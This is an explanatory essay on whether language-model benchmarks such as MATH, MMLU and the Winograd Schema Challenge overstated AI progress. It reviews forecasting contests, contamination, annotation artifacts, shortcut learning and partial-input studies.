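# Were AI benchmarks easier than they looked? Testing one explanation for fast AI progress

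## The forecasts that fell short and the explanation from easy tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Between 2021 and 2025, AI systems passed several hard benchmarks years before forecasters expected, including one of high-school competition mathematics and one of exam questions in subjects from elementary arithmetic to law. Perhaps AI ability grew faster than people foresaw, or perhaps the benchmarks were easier than they looked and scores rose faster than the abilities they were meant to measure. The forecasting record alone cannot settle this, because underrating AI systems and overrating a test's difficulty both lead forecasters to predict scores that are too low.

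### How a language model takes a test

Most of the surprise came from language models. Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge body of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token more likely. Many developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on narrower material. To score the finished model, researchers give it test questions, usually after a few solved examples, and a program compares its answers with an answer key. The model's accuracy is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and the state of the art is the highest accuracy any system has reached so far.

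Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and set aside 5,000 as the test. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7, made up of one yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. The model writes out an answer instead of choosing from options, and the answer counts only if it matches the key, apart from some differences in notation.

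The best model of early 2021 got 6.9% on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The team estimated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach even 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had about 10^11. They concluded that bigger models would not be enough and that progress would need new algorithms.

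MMLU is a multiple-choice test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues gathered its 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from practice exams and other free material online. In one high-school mathematics question, the test-taker counts the numbers in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and chooses among 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). In a professional medicine question, a man has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker picks which of four blood vessels the surgeon damaged. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, a smaller model fine-tuned on other question sets scored 48.9%, and untrained people whom the team recruited online scored 34.5%. The team estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts in each subject would score 89.8% overall.

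They built MMLU because earlier tests had quickly become too easy for models. Models had overtaken people on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, within a year, and the team took this as a sign of a "disconnect between our benchmarks and the actual capabilities of these models". The suspicion that scores overstate models' abilities therefore predates the surprising results it is now used to explain.

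### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at UC Berkeley and a co-author of both tests, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Alongside MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt chose Something Something v2, a test of recognising actions in short videos, and adversarial CIFAR-10, in which a system must label small photographs that an attacker has subtly altered to fool it. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes across the four years. Contestants entered probability distributions, so the results could show whether they were too confident as well as whether they were wrong.

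For June 2022, the contestants' central estimate on MATH was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the forecast distributions. According to *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya and Piper, 2023), the contestants had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so nearly four years of forecast progress happened in less than one.

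*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported the MMLU result, a score of 67.6% by DeepMind's Chinchilla model. This already exceeded the contestants' forecast of 63.4% for June 2023, although Chinchilla was much smaller than its predecessor, Gopher.

The MATH result came from Google's model Minerva, which *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) presented at the very end of June. Ajeya and Piper date it to the day before the deadline, Steinhardt to the day itself. The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%. If Google had waited until July, the contestants' forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest would have recorded no surprise on MATH that year. One reading a year is a poor measure of speed when a score jumps like this. But a later release would only have moved the forecasters'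 error to the next year, when their forecast of 21% would have failed instead.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also reported the steps that led to 50.3%. They started with PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers raised the score to 33.6%. They then had the model solve each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. The extra training therefore added about 25 of the 41.5 points, and the vote added the rest. Both steps could raise the score even if the test wasn't easy, although the mathematical web pages might have contained test problems.

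On 272 undergraduate problems that the team collected from MIT course materials, the scores at the same three stages were 7.1%, 17.6% and 30.8%. The gain therefore extended beyond the familiar benchmarks, but the course materials were also public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

On the two vision benchmarks, scores rose somewhat faster than the forecast of 73.0% for Something Something v2 but fell somewhat short of the forecast of 70.4% for adversarial CIFAR-10, the contest's only test of robustness. The shortfall could be read as support for the explanation from easy tests, since adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark where an opponent exploits a system's reliance on fragile cues. However, it is a single benchmark, the miss was modest, and image classifiers made no advance that year comparable to that of language models.

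### Bad forecasters or a surprising year?

Hypermind's interface capped the width of the distributions on some questions, so contestants could not always enter as much uncertainty as they felt. This may explain part of the MMLU miss. One contestant estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside their 90% interval without the cap, but was fairly sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a separate forecast of MATH performance in 2026, with no limit on the shape of the distribution. Minerva's score, achieved four years before that date, was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast.

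Steinhardt would have done worse than his contestants. When he first saw their forecasts in 2021, he was "still surprised" that they expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and he was not sure that his own range would have reached 50%. He suspected that most of his colleagues expected even less progress, though hardly any of them had written down a prediction. In his workshop talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted".

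Forecasts improved quickly once people had seen Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023, and he graded them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*. The state of the art on MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4%, his 66th percentile. The crowd forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time he registered were about as accurate as his. Hypermind's contestants did worst, and the MMLU result was again far above their range. Some of the later errors were overestimates. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd median for June 2023 was 76.3% and the lower quartile was 70.7%, both above the actual result.

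Forecasters also did not consistently underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy, which had funded the Hypermind contest, later cited a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. The large misses were mostly on language benchmarks in 2021 and 2022. Later forecasts were closer, but this reveals little about the tests themselves, because forecasters can learn to predict inflated scores just as well as accurate ones.

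### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger forecasting exercise was under way when Minerva appeared. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity and on nearer events that might be relevant to those threats. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the institute wanted two groups with different kinds of expertise. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their record of accurate predictions, mostly over short periods. The domain experts had studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other relevant fields. The two groups had 169 members in total.

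Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes a four-stage tournament in which participants refined their own forecasts in discussion with a team and wrote out their reasons. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good rationales. Hypermind's contestants competed for a fixed pot and had reason to keep their arguments to themselves, so the institute's tournament is the better test of what careful people could have known.

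By mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 questions had resolved. Three of them concerned scores on language benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the outcome AI systems went on to reach:

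| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

None of these numbers is absurd on its own, since events with a probability of 9% happen about one time in eleven. The three questions are not independent, because a better language model raises all three scores, so the table shows something closer to one mistake about language models than three separate mistakes. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to roughly one in 740, which would be damning.

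The superforecasters underestimated progress partly because they missed recent results. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored, and they raised it later. The experts, who followed the field, started higher but also underestimated progress. Both groups gave even lower odds to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

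The same participants were too hopeful about green technology, so general caution about technology does not explain why their AI forecasts fell short. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups do seem to have underestimated how much money would go into AI. They forecast that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100–180 million. In 2023, Ajeya and Piper thought this was far too low and expected a run of over $1 billion by 2025.

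### Four ways for a test to be easy

In a comment on Ajeya and Piper's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that MATH was easier than it looked. He had downloaded the dataset and found that many of the problems, perhaps most, were "simple plug-and-chug". Students had an hour for 20 problems, or three minutes each, and he suggested that the time limit might explain their modest scores. Barnett didn't count the simple problems, so this is one reader's impression. People mean at least four different things when they call a benchmark easy, and his complaint covers only one of them.

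A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without using the skill the test was meant to measure. On a multiple-choice medical exam, someone who knows no medicine can still rule out two implausible options and guess between the others. Grading only the final answer, as Lewkowycz and colleagues did with Minerva, also gives credit for a correct number reached through bad reasoning.

Annotation artifacts are patterns that a test's creators or the process of making it leave in the items, and that give away answers. For example, if question writers tend to make the correct option longer than the false ones, a model can score well by preferring long options. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that MMLU would avoid such "spurious cues" because they tested models without first fine-tuning them on a large set of similar items. This prevents a model from learning quirks specific to MMLU, but does less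 to stop it from exploiting habits common to exam writers, which it can learn from the rest of the web.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Both benchmarks are vulnerable to it because the MMLU questions came from free websites and many of the MATH problems appear on a public forum for competition mathematics. The rules for the 2023 forecasts excluded systems whose developers had trained them on the test set, but a developer who trains a model on a large part of the web may include test items by accident.

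The last version of the explanation is that the benchmarks test narrow skills. The model has these skills, but people read too much into its score. Picking the right vessel from a list of four takes real medical knowledge, but it is a small part of being a doctor. MATH problems have short answers that a program can check, whereas much of mathematics consists of proofs.

Any of these could explain the forecasters' miss only if forecasters couldn't tell in 2021 that the tests were easier than they looked. At the time, the best model failed 93% of the MATH problems. The main rival explanations are that developers had more computing power and investment than forecasters allowed for, better training data, and new training methods. These can be true alongside the easy-test explanation, and the same change can contribute to both. For example, additional mathematical text in the training data may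 teach a model algebra and also include the test problems.

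## What each version of the explanation predicts

Shortcuts, annotation artifacts, contamination and narrow skills can all make a score look more impressive than it is, but they should lead to different results when researchers change the test. If a model has memorised the answers, its score should fall on new questions of the same kind. If it relies on clues in the wording, its score should hold up on new questions with the same clues and fall once researchers remove them. If the skill is real but narrow, its score should hold up after both changes, and the model should show weakness only on different tasks.

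### False scores and narrow skills

A test has construct validity if it measures what its creators claim it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly and have to infer them from people's answers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. For MATH, the background concept would be mathematical ability in the loose everyday sense. The systematized concept would be an exact definition of that ability, settling, for instance, whether it includes writing proofs. The instrument is the set of problems and its scoring rule, and the measurements are the marks for individual answers. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Readers then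 have to decide what a score of 50% means.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles presenting them, 53.4% gave any evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures describe what the benchmarks' creators reported, so a benchmark without such evidence may still be good.

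In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to researchers treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones toward flexible, general AI. GLUE, for example, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, but it is a finite collection of tasks that its creators chose. This objection would stand even if every GLUE score were accurate.

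People often treat two complaints about benchmarks as one. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 surveys of machine-learning research, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) write that advances "often evaporate under closer scrutiny" or turn out to apply less widely than people hoped. An advance evaporates when the score was false and the model cannot reliably solve even the kind of problem on the test. Even when the score was accurate, an advance can apply less widely than hoped because the skill was narrower than people assumed.

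Both complaints can apply to the same benchmark. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to be generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they think contamination has probably contributed to rising scores. They also want more clarity when people extend the results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Clean training data would fix the contamination, but a high score would still be weak evidence of general logical reasoning.

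The two complaints also explain the forecasters' miss in different ways. Hypermind's contestants predicted published scores, so any points that models gained from leaked answers count directly towards the miss. Narrowness contributes only if contestants believed the test demanded broader skills than it did. Someone who thought MATH required general reasoning would have expected slow progress and been surprised when a narrower skill was enough to pass. In that case, the score could be genuine even though the test was easier than it looked. To check this, researchers would need to know what forecasters thought the test demanded as well as what the models can do.

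### Why ordinary testing misses shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify the objects by position.

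Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data. The creators of most machine-learning benchmarks at the time collected one pool of examples and split it at random into a training set and a test set, so both came from the same source. In the star and moon images, a network could succeed by recognising shapes, by noting positions or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score well on the ordinary test, so the score doesn't show which one the network uses. A changed test exposes only the shortcuts that the change disrupts. Varying the size of the objects, for example, would make the pixel-counting rule fail but not the position rule.

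The same problem has affected medical systems. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. Collecting more data often doesn't help. Cows stand on grass in most photographs, so a larger collection mostly preserves the link between cows and grass.

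Geirhos and colleagues propose that researchers should never credit a high-level ability for a result that a shortcut can adequately explain. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan wrote for animal behaviour in 1903. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a high-level ability, though they accept that neural networks can acquire such abilities. A clue that raises a guesser's score from 25% to 40% on a multiple-choice test can't adequately explain a score of 90%. Many of their examples are image classifiers trained on a single dataset, so they are weaker evidence about language models that take a test such as MMLU without fine-tuning on similar questions.

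### How much of a miss can inflation explain?

Let S be a model's score on the old test and R its score on a fresh equivalent, meaning a new test of the same kind and difficulty whose items the model can't have seen. Score inflation is S − R. If F is the forecast, the forecasters missed by S − F, and the share of the miss that inflation can explain is

(S − R) / (S − F)

On MATH in June 2022, S was 50.3 and F was 12.7, so the miss was 37.6 points. If Minerva had scored a hypothetical 8 points lower on a fresh copy of MATH, R would have been 42.3, and inflation would explain 8/37.6, or 21%, of the miss. For inflation to explain all of it, Minerva would have had to score only 12.7% on the fresh copy, losing three-quarters of its marks.

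The same inflation would explain a larger share of a smaller miss. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, 10.5 points above the forecast of 57.1%. Eight points of inflation would explain 76% of that miss.

The calculation has several weak points. If the fresh copy is slightly harder than the original, the extra difficulty looks like inflation. Small fresh copies also make the estimate imprecise. With 200 new problems, random variation alone would put the 95% range for an 8-point drop at roughly 1 to 15 points, so inflation could explain anywhere from 3% to 40% of the MATH miss. Forecasters may also have allowed for some inflation, and only inflation they didn't expect can explain their surprise. For example, lucky guesses raise every model's score on MMLU, but forecasters could see that effect in earlier scores. On MATH this correction is small because earlier scores were so low.

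A more serious problem is that R depends on how researchers write the fresh copy. If they use the original method, the new questions will contain the same artifacts, allow the same shortcuts and test the same narrow range of skills. S and R will then both be too high, and the difference between them will reflect contamination but not the other flaws. The formula therefore bounds only the part of the miss that comes from exposure to the old questions.

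Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found a clear case of this in CLADDER, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It can produce new questions at will, so it seems well protected against memorisation. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, set to reason before answering, scored 94.7% on them, compared with 94.1% to 95.2% on the four public CLADDER sets. S − R was close to zero, so a fresh-copy study would have found no inflation.

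Other checks on the same questions gave very different results. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as a question's length, the presence of certain words and whether the first probability was larger than the second. It scored 87%. For one type of question, the correct answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does *not*. When the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities needed to work out the answer, language models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

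Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from public copies of its questions. They inferred this without being able to inspect the commercial models' training data. However, they showed that such learning is possible by training four open models on 16,000 public examples, which raised their scores from between 52% and 64% to above 94%. The models may still do some real reasoning, since deleting the probabilities lowered their accuracy, but a score of 94.7% doesn't show how much.

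### What each kind of study can detect

Researchers have used several other designs to look for flaws in tests. The table also includes time to saturation and events without a test, two kinds of evidence that are relevant to the explanation but do not come from examining individual questions.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial input | Remove information needed to answer and see whether the score survives | Artifacts and shortcuts that work without the missing part | Shortcuts that need the whole question; narrow skills |
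| Altered questions | Change names, numbers or wording but keep the same kind of problem | Memorised wording and reliance on fragile cues | Shortcuts that the change leaves intact; narrow skills |
| Fresh copies | Write new questions to match the old ones | Contamination with the old questions | Artifacts, shortcuts and narrowness that the copy inherits |
| Searches of training data | Look for test questions or close matches in the data | Contamination | Whether exposure raised the score; anything in data that developers keep private |
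| Transfer | See whether improvement on one test carries over to different tests of the same ability | Narrow skills and training aimed at one test | Flaws that the tests share |
| Checks for faulty graders | Re-mark answers and inspect the answer key or scoring program | Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail | Right answers reached by memory or shortcut |
| Time to saturation | Measure how soon the best systems score near the ceiling and become hard to tell apart | Tests that no longer separate the best systems | Whether the test was easy or progress was fast |
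| Events without a test | Compare forecasts with outcomes that involve no fixed set of questions | Whether the surprise extends beyond benchmarks | Which flaw, if any, raised benchmark scores |

Partial-input tests show that a clue exists, but not that a model uses it. The random forest's 87% on CLADDER shows that surface features predict most answers, but GPT-5.5 could have reached the same answers by reasoning. The experiments with deleted probabilities made reasoning a less likely explanation. Those results are still ambiguous on a public test, because a model that has memorised a question may recall the answer from a fragment of it.

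Searching training data for exact matches also misses soft contamination, in which the data contain the same problem in different words. Faulty graders, unlike the other flaws, can either raise or lower scores. If the answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for correct answers, and the score understates its ability.

Transfer is the most direct test of narrowness, but models can fail to transfer for other reasons. Clarke and colleagues gave commercial models CounterBench, an independently produced test with similar causal questions. The models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about as well as guessing, which Clarke and colleagues take as evidence that success on CLADDER does not generalise. Yet the random forest trained on CLADDER's surface features scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the two tests share some exploitable patterns. Models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 also scored almost the same, which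 is odd given how much they differ in ability. The instruction to answer in one word, or some flaw in CounterBench, may account for part of the failure.

Correlations between benchmarks seem to offer easier evidence of transfer. If each high score came from a separate trick, a model's result on one benchmark would be little help in predicting its results on others. But Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that every pair of the twelve benchmarks he studied correlated positively across 96 model configurations that had scores on all of them. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and a single underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

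That factor also tracked release date, which explained about half of its variation. Newer models tend to have better training methods and newer data, so two scores can rise together even if skill at one test doesn't help with the other. After Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points, but most of the common pattern remained. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a similar dominant factor on an older leaderboard, where it appeared to stand in for model size.

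Kearns argues that many imperfect benchmarks can together give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. Averaging reduces independent errors but doesn't remove errors the benchmarks share, such as those caused by a multiple-choice format that rewards the same guessing strategy everywhere.

Success on a second multiple-choice test may reflect skill at multiple choice, so evidence of transfer is stronger when the second test also changes the format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings from benchmarks of different capabilities often agreed as closely as those from benchmarks of the same one. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, such as the same task structure or scoring format, agreed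 more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same capability.

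## Tests that could be passed with part of the question missing

Partial-input tests hide part of each question from the model. They are easiest to understand through natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true, must be false, or could be either.

### Giveaway words

Two large datasets for this task are SNLI and MultiNLI, which is also part of GLUE. SNLI's creators showed photo captions to crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the true sentence was that at least three people were on the dock, the possible one was that she was selling the sticks to provide for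 her family, and the false one was that she was not taking money for them.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It should have done little better than the 34.3% that comes from always choosing the most common answer, but it scored 67.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

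The clues came from the workers' habits. To write a false sentence quickly, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For sentences that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made them longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample answers for a caption about two dogs running through a field mentioned "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Even the most informative words were fairly rare, so the classifier had to combine many small clues.

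Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test into easy questions, which the classifier had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three strong models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that this model used the clues. But a model that used only the classifier's clues would have failed nearly all the hard questions, so this one must also have used the first sentence or subtler clues.

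Other datasets had the same problem. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that on six of ten datasets, a model that wasn't shown the first sentence of each pair did better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Arguments without claims and questions without pictures

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a system reads a claim and a reason and picks the background assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In its best run, the language model BERT scored 77%, three points below the average for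 untrained people.

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run reached 71%. One clue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the questions. The assumption containing it was right in 61% of those questions. Niven and Kao explained the six-point gap between 71% and BERT's best score on the full questions by adding up the small gains from restoring the reason and the claim. This is weak evidence because it compares best runs, and scores varied widely between runs.

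In their next, more convincing experiment, they added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, so that the other assumption became correct. A system that ignores the claim gets exactly one of the two versions right, or 50% overall. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%.

The test's creators had nearly discovered this themselves. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that their models did no better than guessing after they added reversed copies to the training data. They took this as evidence that nobody could solve the task from words and phrases alone. Niven and Kao's results suggest that the models failed because the copies had removed the clues.

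Tests with free-form answers can also have this weakness. VQA is a dataset of questions about photographs with short free-form answers. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked about things that weren't there, and always answering "yes" scored 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a". A model given only the questions scored 48.2% overall, compared with 27.4% for always answering "yes" and 60.4% for the best model that was also given the photographs.

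To weaken these clues, Goyal and colleagues showed crowd workers 24 similar photographs for each question and asked them to pick one that would change the answer. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, most questions appear with two similar photographs and two different answers. The best model's score fell to 54.2%, and the score of the model without photographs fell to 41.4%. The difference between them was about 12 points on the old test and 13 on the new one, so the rebalancing mostly removed points that came from guessing, and the models had already made some real use of the photographs.

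Some answers could still be guessed without the photographs. After retraining on the new data, the model without photographs still scored 43.0%. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) notes that "2" was still the answer to 27% of the "how many" questions in the new training set.

On all three tests, models given only part of the question achieved most of the best model's improvement over the guessing baseline. The share was about 63% on SNLI, nearly 80% on the argument test and 63% on the first VQA dataset.

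### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010, Hector Levesque designed a test that he hoped would be immune to such tricks. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom took part in the test's history, recount it in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Levesque took the idea from an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Readers seem to need common sense about councils and protests to tell which group is meant.

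Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and the change switches which noun a pronoun refers to. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue that doesn't involve the changed words points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is right only half the time. For instance, a system that always chooses the most recently mentioned noun would average 50%.

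Clues that involve the changed word could still give away the answer, so Levesque's rules excluded sentences with obvious ones. They ruled out a sentence in which a race car zooms past a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "race car" and "fast" often appear together.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The version that researchers most often use has 273 sentences. Some colleagues had doubts from the start. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow problem without making progress on understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the problem.

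At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 related pronoun problems. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached about 72% on the 273 sentences. By November, another team had reached 90.1%, compared with 92% to 97% for people.

Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 sentences did contain artifacts, in the form of word associations that gave away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. These sentences can't explain the high score, because a system that solved all 37 by association and guessed the rest would score about 57% on average.

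In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar and colleagues blamed models' strong results on lenient scoring, remaining artifacts and knowledge picked up from large training sets. When they corrected for these by changing the scoring, training and data, the models' performance dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues point out that this analysis covered models fine-tuned for the task and does not apply to later successes without fine-tuning.

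### WinoGrande

The team that scored 90.1% also suspected that the test overstated what models could do. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write tens of thousands of similar problems and had other workers check them. The team then removed problems that contained statistical clues to the answer. They used RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to turn each problem into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and tested each one on the problems outside its sample. In each round, the team discarded up to 500 of the most predictable problems among those the classifiers solved at least 75% of the time. This filter reduced the set from about 47,000 problems to 12,282.

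RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. When the model was given only the words around the missing name, it scored 50.0%, so those words alone contained no clue it could use.

RoBERTa scored lower partly because the team had removed the problems that RoBERTa's own representations made easy to predict. Some of those problems may have been easy for legitimate reasons. The filter also often removed only one sentence of a pair, so about a third of the remaining problems have no twin and lack the protection of Levesque's design. Kocijan and colleagues add that many of the problems are flawed and break his rules.

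RoBERTa set a record of 90.1% on the original challenge after fine-tuning on the WinoGrande problems, including those that the filter had rejected. Sakaguchi and colleagues did not settle whether it had learned common sense from these problems or artifacts that both sets share.

### What the challenge's creators concluded

Kocijan and colleagues, who include the prominent skeptic Gary Marcus, accept that language models have largely beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge. They think it was easy for people and easy to score, but not an adequate test of common sense. Its creators assumed that a machine would have to resolve pronouns the way people do. Models instead learned to do it from huge amounts of text and, as far as the researchers can tell, still don't reason reliably about the same facts elsewhere. For example, a model might work out that "it" is the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit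 in the suitcase because it's too large", but fail to use the same knowledge to plan how to pack.

They also think it possible, and perhaps likely, that language models would solve new schemas about subjects missing from the collection. They therefore object mainly to the test's narrowness. They suggest that future tests use longer tasks with free-form answers, although these are harder to mark automatically.

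### Clues in newer benchmarks

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. According to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), Turner and Kurzeja scored well on its original multiple-choice version without using the questions, partly by picking the odd one out among the options. In 2025 TruthfulQA's creators released a version with one true and one false answer per question.

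Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of these answers, including their length and the number of negations and hedging words. It never saw the questions, but it scored 68.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the count of negations, it scored 62.5%. The subject matter explains some of this, because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

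They checked 13 other benchmarks the same way. The worst was HaluEval QA, where the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. On two others, BoolQ and PIQA, the six features were almost useless.

The team also cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs of answers to 476, on which the classifier scored only 52.2%. They ranked 14 open models on both versions, and the two rankings agreed about as well as they did when the same number of pairs was removed at random. The clues therefore do not seem to have favoured some models much over others, although they could have raised all the scores by a similar amount.

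A language model can predict the correct answer better than six surface features can. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Chandak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model to choose between the answers without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. The model may have used knowledge rather than a shortcut, however. If the options are "Bats are blind" and "Bats can see", someone who knows about bats can choose correctly without the question.

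### Does a model use the clues it could use?

Even when a partial-input test reveals a shortcut, a model may still have solved the complete question properly. Gururangan and colleagues trained their classifier on the second sentences alone, so it could succeed only by learning clues in them. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports an experiment that removed the first sentence only at test time. BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model scored between 35.2% and 35.8% on MultiNLI, no better than always choosing the most common answer. The models did not answer from the second sentence alone, though they may have combined its clues with information from the first.

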